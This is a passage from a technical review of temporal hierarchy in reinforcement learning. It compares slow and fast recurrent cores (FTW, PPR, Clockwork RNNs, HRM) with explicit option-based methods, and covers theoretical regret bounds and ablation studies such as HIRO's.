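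A companion paper, Schmidhuber's *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, describes tests with 20-step gaps between relevant events. Conventional recurrent networks did not improve in more than a million training sequences, while most runs of a two-network version needed fewer than 5,000. An obvious weakness of the method for agents is that surprising inputs are not always important. A randomly flickering light would keep triggering the higher network even if it was irrelevant to the task.

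Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, used a time constant $T$ instead. Every unit updates at every step, but a unit with a large $T$ moves only a little each time:

$$u_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right) u_{t-1} + \frac{1}{T} \times \text{(new input)}$$

The fast units had $T = 5$ and the slow units had $T = 70$. Without new input, a fast unit loses half its content in about three steps and a slow unit in about 48.

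The network controlled a humanoid robot that learned five behaviours, such as moving a block up and down three times, from recordings of an experimenter guiding its arms. Nobody divided the behaviours into subgoals, but the experimenters gave the slow units a different starting state for each behaviour. Yamashita and Tani say that the network could not have produced several behaviours without this. The experimenters therefore supplied the goal of the whole task, and only its division into movements formed during training.

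Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning*, removed that outside goal and trained a similar network on reward. A simulated two-wheeled robot had to reach three coloured targets in a fixed order, with no signal to indicate which came next. The lower layer had $T = 2$ and the higher layer $T = 8$. Each layer also learned its own value estimate, with a discount factor matched to its speed:

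$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{0.16}{T}$$

This gives 0.92 for the fast layer and 0.98 for the slow one. Only the fast layer's estimate trained the policy directly, while the slow layer's was an extra training target that shaped what the network represented. After training, the robot succeeded in more than 95% of episodes. It reached a similar success rate without the slow layer's estimate, but learned more slowly.

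With a fixed clock, by contrast, slow units do not change at all between updates. In *A Clockwork RNN*, Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014) divided a network into groups that update every 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps. At step 6, only the groups with periods of 1 and 2 update. Slower groups send information to faster ones but receive none from them. On a small spoken-word task, this network misclassified 16.8% of words, compared with 34.2% for an LSTM with about the same number of weights.

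A layer that updates on a fixed schedule can update at the wrong moment, for example just before the agent picks up the key. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) tested a Clockwork network on a robot prediction task whose hidden state changes at irregular times. The network's error was reasonable on ordinary test data but high on a generalisation set. All the recurrent baselines overfitted to the timing of actions in the training data, the Clockwork network most drastically.

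*Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) describes a network that learns when to update its layers. Each layer except the top one has a boundary detector that outputs 1 when a segment ends and 0 otherwise. A higher layer keeps its state unchanged until the layer below detects a boundary, and then it updates. When a layer detects its own boundary, it passes a summary of the segment to the layer above and then resets its state. In text, a layer could update once per word, regardless of the word's length.

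A boundary detector resembles an option's termination function because both learn when a stretch of time should end, but the detector doesn't attach a skill or subgoal to that stretch. Learned boundaries are also harder to train than layers that update on a clock. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so Chung and colleagues had to approximate one.

### The Capture the Flag agent

Jaderberg and colleagues returned to a fixed clock but let training choose its rate. Their agent, called FTW (short for "For The Win"), has two LSTM cores. With $S$ for slow and $F$ for fast, their states follow these equations:

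$$h_t^S = g_S(h_{t-1}^F,\, h_{t-1}^S) \quad \text{when } t \text{ is a multiple of } \tau$$

$$h_t^F = g_F(u_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, h_t^S,\, h_{t-1}^F,\, \mu_t^S,\, \sigma_t^S,\, z_{t-1})$$

The fast core updates at every step from the processed image $u_t$, the previous action $a_{t-1}$ and reward $r_{t-1}$, its own previous state, and the slow core's output. The slow core updates only every τ steps, when it reads the fast core's state, and it never receives the image directly. Both cores can also read from and write to a shared external memory.

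The remaining inputs come from a latent variable $z_t$, a list of numbers that sits between the memory and the actions. At each step:

1. The slow core's state gives a forecast of $z_t$, a normal distribution $P_t$ with mean $\mu_t^S$ and spread $\sigma_t^S$.
2. The fast core takes in the new observation and gives its own distribution for the same variable, $Q_t$.
3. The agent draws a sample $z_t$ from $Q_t$.
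4. Further layers compute the action probabilities and the value estimate from that sample.

Statisticians call a distribution like $P_t$ a prior because it describes what to expect before new evidence arrives. The slow core's state stays fixed between ticks, so its forecast is a single distribution for the next τ steps and can't specify a sequence of moves.

Training maximises the expected return minus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions:

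$$\mathbb{E}[G_t] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For one number in $z_t$, if both distributions have the same spread σ, it equals

$$\frac{(\mu^F - \mu^S)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu^F$ is the fast core's mean. Moving the mean one σ away from the forecast costs 0.5, and moving it three σ away costs 4.5, before multiplying by the weight λ. Small adjustments are therefore cheap and large departures expensive.

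The weight λ starts at a random value between 0.001 and 1. Population-based training tunes it across 30 agents that learn together, replacing weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and randomly changing some of their settings. The full objective has several other terms, including a penalty that keeps the forecast itself near a fixed distribution and losses for extra tasks such as predicting rewards.

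Suppose an agent has just taken the enemy flag and is running home. The slow core can reduce the penalty by forecasting what the fast core will do over the next τ steps. It has to do this without the new images, so the penalty encourages it to store in its state whatever will shape the agent's behaviour, such as the agent's possession of the flag and the route back to base.

The fast core incurs a penalty at every step where it departs from the slow core's forecast, which encourages consistent action. The agent keeps running home when nothing important has changed, but if an opponent appears, swerving may bring enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) give these two benefits, better use of memory and consistent sequences of actions, in *Capture the Flag*, a plain-language account for DeepMind.

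The FTW agent doesn't need a variable that stands for "take the flag home". The numbers in $z_t$ acquire their meaning in training, and the agent gets no reward for making the world match them. The penalty also pulls the fast and slow cores towards each other, so the slow core can move its forecast towards what the fast core already does. In HIRO, the lower level has to move towards the target that the higher level sets.

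The roles of the fast and slow cores can also overlap. The fast core keeps its state when the slow core updates, so it can hold long-term information by itself.

### How slow the slow core is

The FTW agent takes 15 steps per second, and population-based training chooses τ from the whole numbers between 5 and 19. The slow core therefore updates every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds in a five-minute game of 4,500 steps. The agent trains on 100-step segments, which cover 6.7 seconds of play.

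| Tick interval τ | Time between ticks | Ticks per game | Full intervals per training segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.33 s | 900 | 20 |
| 16 steps | 1.07 s | about 281 | 6 |
| 19 steps | 1.27 s | about 237 | 5 |

The slow core's state carries over from tick to tick, so it could hold a decision such as defending the base for the next minute, which would take about 56 ticks at τ = 16. But the architecture doesn't require it to, so calling the core a strategist would be misleading. Only examining the trained network could show whether it holds such decisions.

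Training also makes long plans harder to learn. Error signals don't pass back beyond the start of a 100-step segment, so they can't reach a useful observation from a minute earlier. The value estimate partly makes up for this by summarising the rewards expected after the segment. But the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward 30 seconds away counts for only about 1% of its full value. The learned rewards for intermediate events, such as picking up a flag, are probably a large part of what connects actions to a distant win.

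Agents with explicit subgoals do not necessarily look further ahead than agents with fast and slow recurrent layers. Director picks a new goal every eight steps, and FeUdal Networks train each goal on where the agent is ten steps later. FTW's slow core works on about the same timescale, measured in steps. The explicit designs differ from FTW in what the higher level produces and how the lower level responds to it.

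### The Perception-Prediction-Reaction agent

FTW's fast core receives every observation and carries its own memory past each tick of the slow core, which leaves the slow core's role uncertain. In *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020) introduced the PPR agent, which resets its fast cores at each tick. Any older information therefore has to pass through the slow core.

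Resetting creates a new problem if the same fast core both reads from and writes to the slow core. Information could then circulate from fast to slow and back without much processing. Stooke and colleagues therefore split the fast core into three branches that receive different information:

| Branch | New images | Slow core's state | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Yes | No | Sends a summary to the slow core at each tick |
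| Prediction | No | Yes | Shapes the memory during training |
| Reaction | Yes | Yes | Chooses the agent's actions |

All three also receive the previous action and reward. They share the same recurrent weights, so the design needs only about twice as many recurrent weights as a flat agent. The slow core gets new information only from the perception branch, and the reaction branch sends nothing back to it. In most experiments, the slow core updates every 16 steps and training uses 100-step segments, so it updates about six times per segment. FTW's slow core would update equally often at that setting.

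Each branch produces its own action probabilities, and an extra loss makes the three policies agree:

$$L = \sum_t d(\pi^{\text{react}}_t, \pi^{\text{perc}}_t) + d(\pi^{\text{react}}_t, \pi^{\text{pred}}_t) + d(\pi^{\text{perc}}_t, \pi^{\text{pred}}_t)$$

Here $d$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. Stooke and colleagues compare policies because the hidden states can take arbitrary values, whereas action probabilities have a definite meaning in the environment.

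Suppose the agent reaches a junction in a maze and the goal is to the left, where the agent found it earlier in the episode. The reaction branch receives both the view of the junction and the memory, so it can choose left. The prediction branch doesn't receive the view. It can match the reaction branch's choice only if the slow core has stored the goal's location and the prediction branch can infer from recent actions that the agent has reached the junction. When the two branches differ, the error passes back into the slow core and trains it to store what was missing.

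The perception branch has the opposite limitation. It receives information about what the junction looks like but not about where the goal was, so the loss trains it to extract as much as possible from recent images. Without the goal's location, it cannot fully match the reaction branch's output, and the loss then pulls the reaction branch towards a less decisive choice.

A policy can therefore lower the loss by becoming easier to predict. Stooke and colleagues noticed this problem while developing the agent, when changes that helped on memory tasks made the policy less dynamic and worse at tasks that need quick reactions. They reduced the problem by applying the loss to only some training batches or scaling it by a random amount, so that the agent sometimes learned from reward with less pressure to be predictable.

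PPR separates short-term and long-term memory more strictly than FTW, but its hierarchy is implicit because the slow core does not choose a subgoal and no branch gets a reward for reaching one. The loss is also central to the design, because Stooke and colleagues found that a slow core alone does not ensure that an agent learns better than a flat one.

### Long-range memory at a single speed

A network does not need a slow core to keep information for a long time. An LSTM can do so through its gates. If the forget gate, which sets how much old content stays, remains at $f$ and nothing new enters, the fraction left after $n$ steps is $f^n$, and the memory has a time scale of about

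$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

steps. At $f = 0.9$ that is 10 steps, and at $f = 0.99$ it is 100.

*Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018) derives such gates from the requirement that a network handle sequences that speed up or slow down. To handle long gaps, it proposes setting the gates' starting values to suit the length of memory a task is likely to need. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites a later analysis by Ohno and Kumagai in which the forget gate has the most influence on the time scale.

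Starting values can affect comparisons between architectures. Koutník and colleagues found it crucial to start their LSTM's forget-gate bias at 5. That bias alone gives $f ≈ 0.993$ and a time scale of about 150 steps, while a bias of 0 gives $f = 0.5$ and a time scale of two steps. A two-speed network might beat an LSTM that starts with a bias of 0 partly because of the LSTM's poor starting value.

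Gates can also respond to events, unlike a clock. An LSTM could hold "has key" until the door opens, however long the walk there takes, and then erase it. Its units can work at different speeds, although Chung and colleagues point out that the LSTM does not arrange them in a hierarchy. They also say that it loses a little information at every step, which in practice limits its memory to a few hundred steps.

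Schmidhuber's two-network system shows that a slow network can help train a single-speed one. The lower network learned to predict the higher network's internal state as well as its own next input. In many runs, it developed units that bridged the 20-step gaps on their own through strong self-connections. Ideally, the higher network would then become unnecessary.

A single-speed network can also repeat its computation several times before each action, as one trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban does. The repetition gives it more processing per decision without requiring it to remember anything for longer.

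Some recent designs run that repeated computation at two speeds. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with a fast and a slow module, for puzzles such as Sudoku. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes HRM's computation as slow cycles, each containing a fixed number of fast steps, all within one pass through the network. The slow module is intended to keep the computation from settling too early. This module is slow only relative to the fast one, and its speed is unrelated to how long the agent spends acting in the world.

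Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, turned this network into a reinforcement learning agent for mazes whose doors open and close. They compared a version that kept its internal state between environment steps with one that reset it at every step. Both reached the goal in about 99% of episodes. In randomly generated mazes, the version that kept its state learned faster in four of five runs, which suggests that it reused earlier computation. But the agent could see the whole maze, so the task did not require memory. Both versions also had the fast and slow modules, so the comparison does not show whether two speeds are better than one.

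## What theory proves about temporal hierarchy

In a fully observed Markov decision process, hierarchy cannot raise the best achievable return. The current state contains everything that affects what happens next, so some flat policy that depends only on the state is optimal. A proof that hierarchy helps must therefore concern something else, such as how fast the agent learns, how well it explores, how much computation it needs to plan, or what it can reuse on other tasks.

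### When the agent cannot see everything

Suppose a light at the start of a corridor shows whether the exit at the far end is on the left or the right, with both equally likely. The agent can no longer see the light when it has to turn. A policy that depends only on the current view finds the exit half the time. An agent with two options, "walk down and turn left" and "walk down and turn right", can choose one when it sees the light and succeed every time, because the running option stores what the light showed.

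Under partial observability, options can improve on a flat policy without memory, but not on the best flat policy with memory. An LSTM could store the same fact in its hidden state, and a large enough recurrent network could track any running option along with everything else it stores.

Hierarchy can also create a need for memory, even when the environment is fully observed. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) consider a higher level that is given only the agent's current region of a grid. The agent's chance of reaching the next region depends on where it entered the current one, which can't be determined from the current region alone. They therefore let the higher level use the previous region as well.

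### Faster learning against a permanent loss

Theorists often measure learning by regret, the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent did collect. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, prove that for an agent with a fixed set of options, regret after $T$ steps splits into two parts:

$$\text{regret}(T) = \text{regret from learning to use the options} + T\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)$$

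Here $\rho^*$ is the best average reward per step with primitive actions, and $\rho^*_O$ is the best with the options. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses this split to motivate a new algorithm, arguing that the first part is typically smaller with options because the agent makes fewer decisions. The second part is zero if the options allow an optimal policy, but otherwise it keeps growing however well the agent learns.

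Suppose a flat agent's regret after $T$ steps is $20\sqrt{T}$, while an agent with options has a regret of $10\sqrt{T} + 0.01T$. After 250,000 steps, the agent with options has the lower regret, 7,500 against 10,000. The two are equal at a million steps, and by four million the agent with options has the higher regret, 60,000 against 40,000, so a short experiment and a long one could rank the same two agents differently.

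Fruit and Lazaric work out the first part for a square grid with $d$ cells on each side. The agent has four options, one per direction, and each moves it between 1 and $m$ cells, with every distance equally likely. These options allow an optimal policy, so there is no permanent loss. Leaving out a negligible term, the upper bound on regret with options, divided by the bound without them, approaches

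$$\left(1 + \frac{m^2 + m}{2d - 2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}$$

The first factor reflects the harm from overshooting, since a long option can carry the agent past its target cell. The second reflects the gain from making fewer decisions. On a 100×100 grid with $m = 7$, an option lasts four steps on average, so the second factor is 0.5. The first is about 1.28, which gives a ratio of 0.64. The ratio is 0.96 at $m = 20$ and 1.45 at $m = 30$, where the guarantee is worse than without options. A ratio of upper bounds need not match the ratio of actual regrets, but when Fruit and Lazaric measured the actual regrets, the ratio also fell as $m$ grew, then rose and eventually passed 1.

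Making each option move exactly $m$ cells is a small change, but it removes the benefit. The best policy is still available, but the agent may have no direct way to reach a neighbouring cell. The diameter, the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect, grows by a factor of $1 + m^2$, or 50 when $m = 7$. No value of $m$ then meets Fruit and Lazaric's condition for an improvement. Options therefore have to preserve both the best policy and the agent's ability to move quickly between states.

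The comparison also assumes that options have a maximum duration. When an option can revisit a state before it ends, the bound with options eventually becomes worse than the bound without them. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness of options or a by-product of their proof.

### Many tasks and repeated parts

Emma Brunskill and Lihong Li published the first sample-complexity analysis of learning with options in 2014. Sample complexity is the amount of experience an agent needs before it is very likely to be close to optimal. They studied lifelong learning, in which an agent faces a series of tasks and can carry options over from one to the next. According to *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026), their analysis assumes the best policy for each subproblem is already known. Fruit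 and Lazaric say that its bound measures learning at the level of options and doesn't translate directly into a bound for the original problem.

Repetition within a single task can help in the same way. In a building with 100 identical rooms of 25 cells each, a flat learner treats all 2,500 cells as separate, while a learner that knows the rooms are alike has only 25 to learn about. In 2020, Wen and colleagues proved a regret bound that depends on the size of one part instead of the size of the whole problem. Jonsson and colleagues point out that the algorithm that achieves this bound doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. The benefit comes from knowing that the parts repeat, which an agent can use without acting hierarchically. Wen and colleagues also gave a planning method that combines separate policies for the parts, but it requires knowing the value of each exit from a part in advance,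 a requirement that Cipollone and colleagues consider unrealistic.

In these results, someone supplies the solutions to the parts or the values of their exits. Jonsson and colleagues remove that requirement with an algorithm that learns both levels at once. When rewards are sparse, it needs a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{S A N^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{R\, S A N^2 H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

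for a similar flat algorithm, ignoring logarithms. $S$ is the number of states within a room, $A$ the number of actions, $N$ the number of subproblems the agent tackles per episode, $H$ the steps allowed for each, ε the tolerated error and $R$ the number of rooms. With 100 rooms, the hierarchical bound is 100 times smaller. When rewards are frequent, it is smaller only if $H^2 < R$, so subproblems of eight steps would require more than 64 rooms.

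The advantage depends on several assumptions. Only the hierarchical algorithm is told that all rooms work the same way. Its bound is also relative to the best hierarchical policy, which may be worse than the best flat policy, the benchmark for the flat algorithm. And a nearly optimal solution to a subproblem must have nearly the same outcome as the optimal one. If one exit from a room is worth 1 and another 0.99, a policy that takes the second is nearly optimal for the subproblem but leaves the agent in a different place. In every example that Jonsson and colleagues know to meet their conditions, the best policy for each subproblem always ends in one particular state.

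The experiments tested the hierarchical algorithm on grids of 4 to 324 rooms, with three random seeds. The number of episodes before it stopped grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 121 rooms. With few rooms, the flat algorithm met its stopping rule sooner, although the hierarchical one found a good policy in fewer episodes.

An alternative method trains one level at a time while the other stays fixed. *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) bounds the regret of this method, but the bound includes a coefficient for how much the agent's experience shifts as the other level changes. Jonsson and colleagues note that the paper doesn't bound that coefficient, so the guarantee could be weak.

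The largest proven gap between learning with and without a hierarchy comes from *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It constructs a family of tasks in which regret without the hierarchy grows at least in proportion to $2^{W/2}$, where $W$ is the number of steps between two important decisions. At $W = 20$, that factor is 1,024. A learner with a perfect hierarchy avoids this exponential growth by planning only at those two decisions, but it gets the hierarchy from an oracle. The paper also describes tasks that seem compatible with a hierarchy but in which an agent using it must lose reward in proportion to the episode's length.

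### The cost of commitment

Sticking with an option until it ends can lose reward, even when the options are good. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the loss caused by committing to options while acting from the loss caused by training the higher level on the assumption that it will commit.

In a grid example, the agent walks around an obstacle to a goal, loses 1 point per step, and picks subgoals exactly five steps away. At marked places, a random event moves it further half the time. On the left-hand route, this can carry it one cell past its subgoal. An agent committed to its subgoal walks back to it, while an agent that chooses again at every step carries on and saves two steps. If the higher level is also trained to choose again at every step, the agent takes the right-hand route, where the random events help more.

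| Training of the higher level | Average steps when committing | Average steps when choosing again every step |
|---|---|---|
| For commitment | 12 | 11 |
| For choosing again every step | 14 | 8 |

The 8 is also the best any flat policy can achieve here. Liu and Jing prove that, apart from ties, the four results always come in this order in a two-level hierarchy if the environment is fully observed, the lower-level policies stay fixed, and each higher-level policy is optimal for the way it was trained. With three or more levels, they need an extra condition, because a middle level may optimize a reward of its own, and interrupting it from above can then make the result worse.

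The theorem ranks the results but does not give the size of the gaps between them. In the grid example, the fully committed agent takes four extra steps on a journey of eight, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose an option takes 100 steps, and half the time the first step reveals a shortcut that would finish the task in ten more. The committed agent always takes 100 steps, while one that reconsiders averages about 56. With a 1,000-step option, the averages would be 1,000 and about 506, and the loss keeps growing without limit as the option gets longer.

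Liu and Jing also measured the effect in trained agents. In a version of the four-room grid where a third of moves could slip, option-critic agents with eight options needed 28.9 steps to reach the goal when they committed to each option, and 23.4 when they chose again at every step. Training the higher level to choose at every step reduced this to 16.8. HAC, an agent with explicit subgoals, was tested on a simulated four-legged robot. When it stopped committing to each subgoal after training, its success rate rose from 49% to 72% in a randomised navigation task, but only from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version.

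However, agents that reselected an option at every step from the start of training did worse. Frequent switching interrupts an option before it finishes, so its policy gets little usable experience. The evidence therefore favours committing to options while the agent gathers experience and dropping the commitment afterwards. A flat recurrent agent avoids the drawbacks of commitment but also lacks its benefits during exploration.

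### When separately learned parts fit together

Cipollone and colleagues give conditions under which an agent that learns each part of a task separately can't do poorly on the whole task. They start from a simplified model in which each state stands for a region of the real environment. The model must be realizable, meaning that for each move it predicts from one region to another, some option can reproduce that move with about the same probability, duration and reward. This has to hold from every state where the agent might enter the first region. The model must also be optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates what an option can achieve.

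Under these conditions, the agent can plan in the simplified model, carry out each planned move with its matching option, and lose at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\bar{\gamma}) + \beta \bar{S}}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar{\gamma})}$$

compared with the best flat policy. Here α is the largest shortfall in reward, β the largest shortfall in the discounted probability of reaching the next region, $\bar{S}$ the number of regions, and $\bar{\gamma}$ the simplified model's discount factor. If both shortfalls are zero, the combined policy is optimal.

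The guarantee weakens quickly as the shortfalls grow. For example, if three regions each take at least four steps to cross and γ = 0.95, the lowest possible $\bar{\gamma}$ is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 20. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires β below about 0.00015, even if α is zero. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but the bound alone guarantees little for options that are only roughly right.

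How the environment is divided also matters. In one of Cipollone and colleagues' grids, the agent can enter a region from the same neighbour at two places, 11 and 21 steps from the exit. With γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities of reaching the exit are about 0.57 and 0.34, and a single prediction can't be close to both. Cipollone and colleagues also prove that the simplified model can shorten the planning horizon only if moving between regions takes several steps and rewards are sparse. If the agent earns the maximum reward at every step within a region, $\bar{\gamma}$ must equal γ and the horizon stays the same.

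### What applies to recurrent agents

These bounds assume that the agent observes the full state. Under partial observability, a recurrent agent has to act on its history instead. If each history is treated as a state, ten possible observations give 10¹⁰⁰ states for histories of 100 observations, so a bound proportional to the number of states would be useless.

The main theoretical support for a slow recurrent core is El Hihi and Bengio's argument that error signals fade less when they pass through fewer updates. This argument doesn't show how many episodes the agent needs or whether what it learns will transfer to another task. The theorems about options do address sample use, but they don't cover Option-critic, HIRO and Director, whose deep networks aren't guaranteed to meet the proofs' assumptions. The theory is therefore a poor basis for ranking these methods against recurrent agents.

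### Where the options come from

Most of the positive results assume that good options, or at least good subproblems, are available before learning starts. Jonsson and colleagues' 2026 result weakens this assumption because the agent learns to solve the subproblems, but someone still has to divide the environment into rooms and define a reward for each subproblem. Cipollone and colleagues' algorithm can learn its options and lower the simplified model's reward estimates when they are too high, but it can't change how the environment is divided.

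Klissarov and colleagues argue that the central question is whether, and over what horizon, the benefits of a learned hierarchy outweigh the effort of finding it. Suppose a flat agent needs a million steps per task, an agent with good options needs 600,000, and finding those options takes two million. Both approaches then take the same total number of steps over five tasks, and the options save steps only from the sixth task on. For a single task, finding and using the options takes 2.6 million steps instead of one million. The bounds for given options concern the 400,000 steps saved on each task and exclude the two million needed to find the options.

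Even that saving is uncertain when an agent discovers its own options. In Fruit and Lazaric's grid, changing the options from variable to fixed distances removed the guarantee, and an option-discovery method won't necessarily avoid such a change unless its objective penalises it. Fruit and Lazaric suggest using their bound as an explicit objective for discovery, much as Brunskill and Li had done with theirs.

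## Experiments that take explicit hierarchies apart

An agent with an explicit hierarchy usually differs from a flat agent in several ways. It holds each choice for many steps, learns from longer stretches of experience, and often has extra networks and rewards. If it does better, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by removing one component at a time, which is called ablation, and by adding single components to flat agents.

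Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) made the first systematic attempt to test the parts of an explicit hierarchy separately, in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Their task was a grid of four rooms with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Earlier studies had let an agent practise, added options that led to the doorways, and found that learning sped up. But those agents had learned their options through experience replay, which means learning again from stored experience. When Jong and colleagues gave the same amount of replay to a flat agent, which had no options, it improved just as much.

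An agent that had four doorway options from the start learned more slowly than one without them. Until it first finds the goal, the agent chooses at random, and every option it tries takes it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. The chance of making five particular choices in a row is 1 in 1,024 with four actions, but 1 in 32,768 when four options are added. The options did help when the agent received them only after 20 episodes, or when it could not use them in the goal's room. In this grid, the effect of options depended mostly on where they led the agent while it was still exploring.

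### Why HIRO beat flat agents

HIRO's results looked like much stronger evidence for hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a chasm and cross over it. After 10 million steps of training, HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts respectively, averaged over ten runs. A single flat policy made almost no progress. VIME, a flat method that rewards exploration, succeeded in 0%, 2% and 0% of attempts.

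Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated the source of this gap in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They kept the corridor and movable obstacle tasks and added two in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. They also set HIRO's goals to be horizontal positions, so that the difficulty of learning a good goal space would not affect the results.

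HIRO's higher level decides only every ten steps, and it chooses positions instead of joint torques. Each of these differences could help the agent learn from its experience or help it gather better experience, which gives four possible benefits:

| | Learning from experience | Gathering experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding every ten steps | Reward information travels back ten steps at a time | The ant gets further before it changes direction |
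| Choosing positions instead of torques | The value of "go left" may be easier to learn than the value of a torque | Random positions lead somewhere, while random torques mostly cancel out |

The effect of holding a choice is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent moves one unit left or right at random at each of 100 steps. Most of the moves cancel out, and its typical distance from the start is √100 = 10 units. If it holds each choice for 10 steps, it makes ten moves of 10 units each, and the typical distance is 10 × √10, or about 32. In general, an agent that takes $N$ steps and holds each choice for $c$ of them spreads to about

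$$\sqrt{Nc}$$

units. An agent that chooses afresh at every step would need 1,000 steps to spread as far as the other does in 100.

In the original HIRO, a single setting fixes both how long the agent holds a goal while exploring and how many steps each of the higher level's training examples covers. Nachum and colleagues split it into two settings and varied them separately. Agents trained on examples that covered only one step did much worse in the corridor and obstacle tasks, but once the examples were slightly longer, lengthening them further gave no clear advantage. Holding goals for longer while exploring helped somewhat in three of the four tasks and made no difference in the corridor. Even an agent that picked a new goal at every step often made real progress, while the flat agents made none, so the length of the decisions explained only part of the hierarchical agents' advantage.

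The next experiment trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It chose joint torques one step at a time and had no goals, but it learned from a mix of 30% HIRO's experience and 70% its own. If the hierarchy made learning easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind even with good experience. It did slightly worse than HIRO in the corridor and about as well in the other three tasks.

The shadow agent did best with three-step returns, which add up three steps of actual reward before relying on the agent's own estimate of later reward. A flat agent that used multi-step returns without HIRO's experience made no progress, so the shadow agent's success depended on that experience. It was still unclear whether a flat agent could gather such experience without HIRO.

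Nachum and colleagues tested two agents that switch between policies but have no higher level that learns which one to choose. Explore & Exploit has one policy that maximises the task reward and another that is rewarded for reaching randomly drawn goals. Every few steps, it picks the goal-reaching policy with a probability of 20% and otherwise picks the task policy. Switching Ensemble has five policies that all maximise the task reward, and it picks one at random every few steps. Each agent matched the hierarchical agent HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the ant had to push a small block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short in the obstacle task. Both agents almost always did better when they kept the same policy for several steps than when they switched at every step.

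Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks comes from exploration. That seems right, but their alternatives differ from ordinary flat agents. Explore & Exploit still has named goals and a separate reward for reaching them, two of the three properties that define an explicit hierarchy. Both alternatives also depend on separate policy networks, and did worse when Nachum and colleagues merged these into one. The experiments show that the learned choice of subgoals is dispensable. VIME's failure on similar tasks suggests that an exploration bonus can't replace trying out sustained behaviours, although VIME and HIRO also differ in other ways.

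The ant tasks were fully observed, so they did not test memory, and none of the agents were recurrent. Nachum and colleagues also did not test transfer to other tasks, which they name as another possible benefit of hierarchy.

### Does hierarchy help with credit assignment?

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) later reported a benefit that exploration cannot explain. It concerns credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. The experiments used grid worlds small enough to store a separate value for every state, which prevented the agents from generalising between similar states. The hierarchical agents were also trained on experience gathered by a flat policy, which removed any advantage in exploration. Over 200 runs per setting, the hierarchical agents still generally reached the goal in fewer steps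 than the flat ones, even after adjustments meant to let reward information travel equally far back in both.

The advantage was smaller against flat agents that passed reward information back along the whole path. These agents stayed competitive, especially in small grids. De Vries and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the hierarchical updates from the hierarchical agent's ability to join partial routes it had learned for different subgoals. Their method stores a policy for every possible goal state at every level, so it would not scale to the ant tasks.

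When the hierarchical agents explored for themselves, they often learned more slowly at first. In a 20×20 grid, a flat agent needed about 3,100 steps on average to find its first reward, while one with three levels needed about 8,000. The lower levels quickly became good at reaching whatever goals the top level set, but the top level was still choosing at random, so the agent efficiently reached goals that didn't help it. Having skills too early also made exploration worse in the four-rooms environment used by Jong and colleagues.

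### FeUdal Networks against an LSTM

Comparing FeUdal Networks with a plain LSTM agent comes closer to contrasting explicit and implicit hierarchy, because both agents have recurrent memory. Vezhnevets and colleagues gave both the same type of image-processing layers and about the same number of weights, and tested them on Atari games and first-person mazes.

In Montezuma's Revenge, FeUdal Networks solved the first room, worth 400 points, within 200 million observations and eventually scored up to 2,600. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points and stayed there until about 900 million. Two of the subgoals that FeUdal Networks learned corresponded roughly to the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and colleagues had specified by hand for h-DQN.

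However, the agents differed in more than their subgoals. Besides having a longer training window, FeUdal Networks used a discount factor of 0.999 in its higher level, while the LSTM agent used 0.99. A reward 500 steps away therefore kept about 61% of its value for the higher level and less than 1% for the LSTM agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues did search more widely for good LSTM settings in this game. They also plotted the average of the five best agents for each method, so the curves show how well each design can perform with good settings and some luck.

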